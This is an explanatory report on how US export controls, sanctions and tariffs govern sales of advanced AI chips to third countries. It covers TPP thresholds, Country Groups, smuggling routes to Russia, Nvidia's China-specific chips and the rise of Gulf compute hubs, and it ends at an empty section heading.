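# Export controls, tariffs and sanctions on AI chips: how they decide which third countries may buy, and why Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states became compute hubs

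## AI chips, their supply chain and the laws that control their sale

Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and GB300, train and run artificial intelligence models and are powerful enough to fall under United States export control. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Since 2023 its rules have also affected what dozens of third countries may buy, meaning countries other than the seller's own and the restricted destinations. They include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which have both set out to become compute hubs, countries that host large numbers of AI chips and sell their use to customers elsewhere. Compute is the processing capacity that chips supply, whether owned or rented.

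The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS claims the right to stop an H100 chip from being shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Riyadh, even if the chip never enters the United States, because of how it is made.

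### From design to server

To design a chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google decide what the circuit must do, describe its logic in an abstract model, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. For a leading AI chip this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the US think tank IAPS. The engineers fit the layout to one manufacturing process at one company's plants, so they cannot simply take it to another manufacturer if a government intervenes.

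The plant then prints the layout onto a silicon wafer, typically 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed coating leaves bare. They carry out hundreds of such steps to build the transistors and wiring. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this work for nearly every leading AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication.

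TSMC depends on a few toolmakers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Japanese firms and three American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are also major suppliers of chipmaking equipment. China is a large customer for all of them. It imported more than $42 billion of this equipment from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, and the three American companies together earned nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025.

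An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and joins it to the memory about eight weeks before shipping. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

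Other companies then build the finished chips into servers in several countries. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* found that goods for building and running AI infrastructure made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, and that Mexico was a key market for both importing and exporting these goods. That would fit an industry that sends parts to Mexico and brings servers back.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments best placed to block it |
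|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML; Japanese firms; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through its technology and tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Server assembly | Many firms, in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere | None alone |

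Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where production happens. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing under outsourcing contracts. They argue that a government needs more than headquarters or production on its territory to control exports. It also needs a law that lets it refuse an export, and the product must be one that the buyer cannot get elsewhere. Server assembly gives a government little leverage because a customer can move the work to another country.

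China also has a choke point. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy come from China. A general breakdown of the trade would still hurt China more than the United States. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

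### Export controls, sanctions and tariffs

Governments regulate this trade with export controls, tariffs and sanctions, which news reports often confuse. An export control restricts goods by forbidding anyone to send a listed item to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without a licence. It still applies after the first sale. A Malaysian company that owns an H100 server and wants to resell it to China needs permission from BIS, just as Nvidia would.

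Sanctions target people, organisations or whole countries. The US Treasury forbids Americans to do almost any business with a sanctioned bank, company or official, so the ban covers loans and ordinary office laptops as well as chips. The Treasury can also threaten to sanction foreign banks and traders that deal with the target.

A tariff is a tax that the importer pays when goods enter a country, and it does not prohibit the sale. An American tariff on servers raises costs for a data centre in Texas, but a buyer in Riyadh who imports the same server directly from Taiwan does not pay it.

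The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A listing is an export control, so an American bank may still hold a listed company's deposits unless the Treasury has acted too. Much of the confusion between export controls and sanctions arises because journalists often write that BIS has "sanctioned" a company on the list.

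### Measuring a chip

An export control on "powerful" chips needs a definition of power. The EAR's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the fastest version of the H100. That figure applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data, a shortcut the EAR doesn't count. Without it, the speed is half as high, about 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives roughly 15,800.

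A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting speed at another precision, because, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. The H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,840, and its 8-bit speed gives nearly the same result. If the results differ, the highest one counts. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. TPP doesn't measure memory, and BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory under a separate entry since December 2024.

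### When a sale needs a licence

Suppose a company in Taiwan has built a server full of H100s and wants to sell it to a data-centre operator in Riyadh. The seller first has to know whether the EAR applies to the server. The EAR covers goods in the United States and goods of American origin wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

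The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sorts by what goes into a product, what kind of product it is, and where it is going. A chip meets the first condition if it derives directly from certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a "major component" that does. The text of the rule on the Bureau's website defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine derived from American technology can therefore bring a Taiwanese plant's output under the rules, provided the product is also of a listed kind and is going to a country or buyer that the particular rule names.

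BIS created two such rules for advanced computing and supercomputers in October 2022, both aimed at China. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more for chipmaking tools and introduced the memory controls. These rules gave Washington a say over machines and components that other countries make.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) explained for foreign-made products.

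Each controlled product has an export control classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them, such as the Riyadh server, fall under 4A090. The most powerful chips, including the H100, are in paragraph "a" of 3A090, and weaker ones are in paragraph "b".

The EAR sorts destinations into Country Groups. Group A:5 holds close partners and A:6 a smaller set of friendly states. D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 countries of missile concern, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A country can be in several groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for advanced chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for instance, was in D:4 but was exempt because it was also in A:6. Saudi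 Arabia was in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so the Riyadh sale needed a licence.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the EAR, but BIS did not enforce it worldwide. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version in force since 19 November 2026 restores the requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

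A sale to a permitted country can still need a licence because of who is buying. The seller must check the Entity List and where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because a sale to a company from a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever that company operates.

BIS also requires licences for certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Since 19 November 2026, these have included supplying a data centre that rents "significant" compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

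A problem at any of these points is enough to require a licence, even if the others raise none. The seller may still avoid an application if the sale fits a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a described class of transactions. Many exceptions are open only to particular Country Groups, so a country's group matters a good deal, though BIS can override it. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, which opened several exceptions to it. But BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, except to named recipients, as the law firm Covington explained.

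If no exception covers the sale, the seller applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval elsewhere, unless the buyer's parent company came from one of those places. The written policy therefore favoured approving the Riyadh sale, but in practice an application can also stay pending, be returned without action or be approved with restrictive conditions. One commenter on the 2022 controls asked BIS to publish how many applications fell into each of these groups and how many it meant to deny. For a buyer with a half-built data centre, a long wait or a burdensome condition can matter nearly as much as a refusal.

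Another commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that companies would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed about the complexity but simplified the chip definition. If the commenter was right, buyers in some third countries are refused chips that they could lawfully be sold.

### Host, seller and route

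A third country can host AI chips, sell them or serve as a transit route for them, and each role poses a different risk for Washington.

A host provides land, electricity and permits for data centres that American companies own and run. Above all, those companies want speed. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 study of data-centre economics, found that how soon a site is powered and running matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year sooner. The United States and the UAE topped the study's country ranking.

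A seller country's own companies buy chips and rent out the compute to customers across the region. The Gulf has plenty of cheap energy, but Lokshin (2026), in the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, gives reasons to doubt that this gives sellers much of an advantage. In a trade model of 85 countries, production costs differed by only 12 to 20 percent, because most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price. Small frictions in regulation, finance or trust can cancel out a gap of that size. Lokshin concludes that sellers are held back mainly by a lack of institutional credibility, which includes geopolitical alignment with their buyers.

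According to both studies, cheap power alone does not make a country a compute hub. A country that wants to become one also does not fully control how soon its data centres can run or how much customers trust it. A chip licence that arrives a year late can leave a data centre idle, much as a missing grid connection would, and customers also see a licence from Washington as a sign of which side the country is on.

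A route is a country through which chips pass on their way to a restricted buyer. Moving chips from an approved buyer or place to an unapproved one is called diversion, and it leaves traces in trade statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although a mismatch in customs records cannot show what any one shipment contained.

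A country can play all of these roles at once, and so can a single building if a local operator rents some racks to an American company and others to a regional one. Renting also lets a restricted customer use chips that never leave the approved site. BIS's recent rules favour the host role. The UAE rule of July 2026 lets eight named American companies receive advanced chips there without a licence, and the November 2026 rule exempts qualifying American-headquartered buyers in the five added countries.

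### Where the compute is

Epoch AI published the most recent global estimate on 27 October 2026, using customs records and domestic production figures. It estimated that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including the Gulf states, together have about 18 percent.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. Capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that pace about 70 percent of it is less than a year old. A country with few chips today could therefore rise quickly in the ranking of countries by capacity if it obtained licences for a year or two of large purchases.

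Each country's share of AI compute depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips are abroad. A Microsoft server in Abu Dhabi, for example, adds to the UAE's share by location but to an American company's share by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

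That is only half of China's share by location, and smuggling may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. China's total would then be about 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world figure, close to the 10 percent in the customs-based estimate.

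All of these numbers are rough, especially the Chinese ones. An earlier dataset, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion for lack of information. Customs records have broader coverage, but they also count chips by where they are located, so a server that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is counted under Malaysia.

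## Sanctions on Russia and Iran, and the trade that went around them

The United States cut Russia off from most advanced electronics eight months before it restricted AI chip exports to China. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export a broad range of chips, computers, telecommunications gear and other listed technology to Russia. It also adopted a policy of denying most applications, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Issues New Export Controls on Russia*. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) names the defence, aerospace and maritime industries, not AI, as the main targets. In November 2026 the controls still kept American AI chips out of Russia's legal market.

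### A coalition built on an exemption

BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules to apply the controls to foreign-made goods. One covers listed kinds of goods if the seller knows they are going to Russia. The other covers a much wider range of goods but applies only to named military buyers, at first 49 in Russia and two in Belarus. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, compared both with the 2020 rule that had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign-made chips, and judged the military one far stronger. BIS extended the controls to Belarus within days so that Russia could not buy through its ally.

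The new foreign direct product rules would have required companies all over the world to get American licences. But BIS exempted exporters in countries that committed themselves to substantially similar controls under their own law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained. The first exempt countries were the 27 EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea joined in March 2022 and Taiwan later, and the coalition grew to 39 economies. Companies elsewhere still had to apply to BIS, which expected its wider claims over foreign-made goods to bring at least 2,000 extra licence applications a year, according to JD Supra.

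The coalition included the home countries of nearly every important company in the AI chip supply chain. Turkey, the UAE, India, Malaysia, China and the Central Asian states did not join.

On 26 August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered systems containing those chips, and future Nvidia chips that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips. RTTNews' *U.S. Imposes New License Requirement For Future Export Of Some Chips* (2022) reported that the government said it was worried about military use in China and Russia. AMD also disclosed restrictions.

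The commercial effect was much larger in China than in Russia. Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in sales to Chinese customers in a single quarter, Fortune (2022) reported. It had already stopped selling to Russia, so it had no sales there to lose.

### The older embargo on Iran

American controls on Iran are older and much broader. Since 1995 the United States has banned nearly all trade with the country, so an American company needs special authorisation to sell Iran an AI chip of any speed. The performance thresholds that matter for China make little difference here.

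US export controls were harder to apply to foreign-made goods. The EAR applied to a foreign product bound for Iran if controlled American parts made up more than 10 percent of its value, so electronics designed and assembled elsewhere could fall outside the rules. In February 2023, after Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian drones, BIS added a foreign direct product rule for Iran. It covers foreign-made electronics, computers, telecommunications and navigation equipment derived from American technology, and simpler parts like those found in the drones.

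European governments have sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme, missiles and drones, but have never imposed a general trade ban like the American one. Washington has relied instead on secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies and banks for dealing with a sanctioned country. In August 2026 it put five more sectors at risk of these sanctions, including technology, according to Al-Monitor's *Economic D-day’s tech risks* (2026).

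### New routes to Russia

Russia legalised "parallel imports" in 2022, which let traders import branded goods without the brand owner's consent. Trade through countries outside the coalition then rose quickly. Bloomberg reported in March 2023 that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. The UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia grew more than sevenfold in 2022, to almost $283 million, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper also found that Turkey had reported $158 million of exports of militarily useful goods to Russia and five nearby states in the first nine months of 2023, about three times as much as a year earlier.

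Hong Kong was a larger channel. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a campaign group, counted about $750 million of such goods shipped from there to Russia between August and December 2023. India became a channel later, and Bloomberg reported that its exports of restricted technology to Russia reached $95 million in July 2024. Most of this trade was in ordinary chips, circuits and machine parts, so the figures show the routes but give little indication of how many AI chips moved along them.

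Geography explains some of the pattern. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, so goods in either country can cross into Russia without a normal customs check. Kazakhstan's trade with Russia is also close to $30 billion a year (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev, Putin Focus on AI Cooperation as Bilateral Trade Nears $30 Billion*), so a few pallets of servers are easy to miss.

Some goods never reached the third country. Finnish Customs' *Preliminary investigation of aggravated regulation offence completed* (2026) describes a company suspected of declaring that 135 trucks were going through Russia to Kazakhstan or Turkey, then leaving them in Russia. The same false declaration would work for processors. In another Finnish case, customs officers suspect a father and son of selling about €2.7 million of chips, processors and other parts to Russia, some of them through Hong Kong,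 according to Mondaq.

In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published the broadest count of Nvidia products reaching Russia, based on Russian customs data. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) reported Yle's finding that Russian companies, most of them already under US or EU sanctions, had bought more than €100 million worth since the invasion. More than 300 companies from the UAE, Thailand, Serbia, China and elsewhere had supplied the goods, and most had made only one shipment. Nearly 80 of the suppliers later came under US or EU sanctions, according to Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. Sanctioning a supplier afterwards does little to hinder a buyer that uses it only once.

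### Lists, clauses and threats to banks

The coalition tried to make these routes more expensive. In 2023 the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up a common list of high-priority goods, based largely on parts that Ukraine had recovered from Russian weapons. By February 2024 the list had 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. Customs codes are printed on the shipping papers, so a bank clerk or a customs officer in Dubai can check a shipment against the list without needing an engineer to work out its export control classification.

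The EU then used private contracts. Since 20 March 2024, EU exporters of high-priority and certain other sensitive goods have had to include a clause forbidding re-export to Russia when they sell to most countries outside the coalition. The contract must also give the exporter a remedy if the buyer breaks the clause. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so a trader in Istanbul can resell to a second trader who has promised nothing, and the European seller may never find out.

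Secondary sanctions put foreign banks at risk. An executive order of 22 December 2023 allowed the US Treasury to cut them off from the US financial system for handling significant transactions that supported Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to include nearly everyone it had sanctioned over the war. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and China began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including some for lawful trade. Large banks need access to dollars, so the threat deters them more than it deters small trading companies, which can close after one deal.

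### The servers that went through India

The best-documented AI shipment took place after all of these measures had begun. Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a drug distributor in Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia, according to Bloomberg's analysis of trade data, quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024). They were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 each. The specifications available for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100 chips. Each server of this model holds eight, so those 998 would have carried nearly 8,000.

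Tom's Hardware reported that the servers had come to India from Malaysia. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported them. The trade data do not identify the final users.

Shreya, a pharmaceutical company that sold AI servers, had long-standing ties to Russia. It was founded in Moscow in 1995 and began shipping technology in September 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024). The Decoder reported that between 2011 and 2013 it borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank that was later sanctioned.

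India had not joined the coalition and considered the server exports to Russia legal, so its customs officers had no reason to stop them. Under American law, the exports were illegal without a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused.

Shreya did not respond to the Resource Centre's request for comment. The US Treasury sanctioned the company on 30 October 2024, within days of Bloomberg's report but after the servers had been delivered.

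This one case is worth nearly three times the €100 million minimum that Yle found for the whole war. The most likely explanation is that Yle counted goods recorded as Nvidia products, while customs papers list these servers under Dell's name. If so, Yle's figure greatly underestimates the total value of Nvidia hardware in Russia.

### What Russia has now

Russia makes no advanced chips, and its companies train AI models on prewar supercomputers with older Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Chervonenkis, built by the technology company Yandex and long the fastest Russian machine on the public Top500 ranking, has about 1,600 A100s. The servers that Shreya shipped in five months of 2024 held around five times as many chips, of a newer and faster generation. Either much of Russia's best hardware is missing from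 the public record or buyers have spread it across many small sites. Even so, 8,000 H100s would be only about 0.05 percent of Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity.

The flow of servers seems to have shrunk since. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the Russian firm Kodik showing that the number of GPU servers reaching Russia by parallel import fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. The 2024 figure is consistent with the Shreya shipments. The 2026 figure may be too low, since smugglers have reasons to hide their shipments. An investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, summarised by RBC-Ukraine, found that H100 and H200 chips had been reaching Russia from China through a network of shell companies until the trade was disrupted in late 2026.

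Chinese-made chips have not yet filled the gap. German Gref, the chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. In October a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state systems because there were no domestic ones, CNews reported in *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

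Russian companies could also rent computing power abroad. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres in 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign data centres with the permission of the security services. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and a month later President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the country. Neither company has said whether it will move work there, and there is no public evidence that Freedom Holding plans to rent to them. Doing so would also be risky, because BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute covers customers based in Russia as well as China. Kazakhstan belongs to both an American-led and a Chinese-led AI initiative, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan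 Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes, so it has reason to keep both sides content.

### What Iran has now

Iran appears to have much less. Its Simorgh supercomputer, unveiled in 2021, cost about $4.5 million and had a planned speed of 1 petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations per second, according to HPCwire (2021). If that figure refers to the 64-bit arithmetic normally used to rate supercomputers, 15 to 30 H100s could match the planned speed, and they would fit in two to four of the servers that Shreya sold. Even Simorgh used some imported hardware, whose origin Iran did not disclose.

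Iran's government has since tried to build a national "GPU farm". When the government announced the plan, Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear which GPUs Iran could get. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, said his office had spent a significant part of its budget for the year to March 2025 on GPUs, and that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were connected to an AI platform, according to CISTC's *VP*. In August 2025 he said the equipment for the farm was ready and all the GPUs should be running by early October, ANA's *VP* (2025) reported.

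Afshin has also claimed that sanctions no longer matter. Iran International quoted him in March 2025 as saying, "If they want to sanction us, Iran has already obtained this technology." But Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that sanctions and isolation had placed severe economic and technical limits on Iran's AI plans. It also pointed to Russia's use of AI in drones as a possible source of technology for Iran. Drones run finished models on small processors, which are far easier to obtain than the thousands of linked chips needed to train a large model. Export controls on data-centre chips therefore do little to stop this kind of military AI. Epoch AI noted that Iran was able to hit a few Gulf data centres during the 2026 war.

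### How much the allies helped

Allied participation in the sanctions did less to keep ordinary electronics out of Russia than its scale would suggest. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods needed on the battlefield were only 10 percent below their level before the invasion. Russia paid more and waited longer, but it got most of what it wanted, largely through China and Hong Kong.

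AI servers should be easier to control because they are bulky, only a few companies make them, and each costs as much as a house. Kodik's figures suggest that the trade did collapse between 2024 and 2026, although they don't show how much of this was due to allied export controls, American pressure on banks or worldwide competition for chips. The coalition's clearest contribution is to leave Russia without a lawful supplier of leading AI chips in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or Europe. Russia must buy either from Chinese manufacturers or from smugglers, who charge a premium and offer no support.

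The United States had no such coalition when it restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands later limited exports of chipmaking tools, but BIS has relied mainly on its foreign direct product rules to stop other countries' companies from selling the chips themselves. Giving up the Russian market cost allied chip companies little, whereas China was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter to Nvidia alone and is one of the largest markets for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

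An agreement among allies would also have left out many of the countries that matter most for diversion. India and Malaysia had no sanctions of their own to enforce against Shreya's server shipments, and the UAE and Turkey had none to enforce against the traders in their ports. Washington can't count on such governments to stop a shipment, so its main chance to influence where chips end up comes before it lets those countries buy them.

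## First limits on China and their extension to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first general rule on AI chips, which was aimed at China. A data-centre operator in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could still order any Nvidia chip. By the end of 2023 that operator needed an American licence, and during 2024 American officials used the licence requirement to bargain over Gulf companies' ties with China.

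### The October 2022 rule

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, a chip needed a licence for China, including Hong Kong, if it met two conditions. It had to have a total processing performance (TPP, a name BIS adopted only later) of at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions.

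BIS cared about the links because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and repeatedly passes its results to the others, so slow links leave fast processors idle. Nvidia's A100 was almost exactly at both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was far above both thresholds.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made civilian buyers hard to tell from military ones. Thea Kendler, the BIS assistant secretary who presented the rule to exporters, described a broader aim in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). She said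 the United States had previously tried to stay a certain distance ahead of its competitors in technologies such as advanced chips, but would now try to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The same rule was also meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. It restricted American tools and parts for Chinese plants that could make advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from supporting those plants without a licence, even with goods that US export rules did not otherwise cover. It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers above a set speed and tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

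### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one feature. On 7 November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering a new chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described the A800 as the first reported American processor made to fit the new rules. The A800 could do as many calculations per second as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

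BIS had covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, so that customers couldn't restore the missing speed with software. Nvidia said in a statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Nvidia also said that production had begun in the third quarter, so it probably designed the chip around the letter BIS sent it in August 2022, which already used link speed as a criterion.

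In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100. The modified chip, the H800, was as fast as the H100 at the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Chinese companies could therefore buy a chip with about three times the TPP of the A100 without a licence, though they still needed one to buy the A100.

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that chips calculate while they wait for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in October 2023 that some chips not covered by the original rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

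BIS refused to delay the October 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment. But the rule's exemption for chips with slower links gave them about a year to stockpile A800s and H800s.

### The October 2023 revision

BIS announced a revised rule on 17 October 2023, with most of it due to take effect on 17 November. On 23 October, BIS told Nvidia that the new requirements applied immediately to its main data-centre chips.

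The revision dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. That caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also expected buyers to try combining many smaller chips, each below the threshold, and added a measure called performance density to prevent it:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. If a designer divided it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold. Each would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be about 19.4.

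BIS put a chip in the strictest category, paragraph "a" of 3A090, if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a designer cut the H100 into four pieces, all four would qualify. Getting each piece below 1,600 would take at least ten pieces, and a system made of that many small chips loses time and power moving data between them.

Paragraph "b" covered weaker data-centre chips that a well-funded developer could still use in large numbers. It applied to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

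The table applies the two rules to the chips that Nvidia sold or wanted to sell in China.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
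| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia responded to the revision with the H20. Its TPP was 32 points under the 2,400 threshold, and because BIS no longer used link speed as a criterion, Nvidia could give the chip the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 remained on sale in China throughout 2024.

The rule's immediate cost to Nvidia was small. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected places had supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The company expected sales there to fall sharply, but it expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. Demand for its chips exceeded supply, so it could sell those barred from China or the Gulf to other customers.

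### How the controls reached the Gulf

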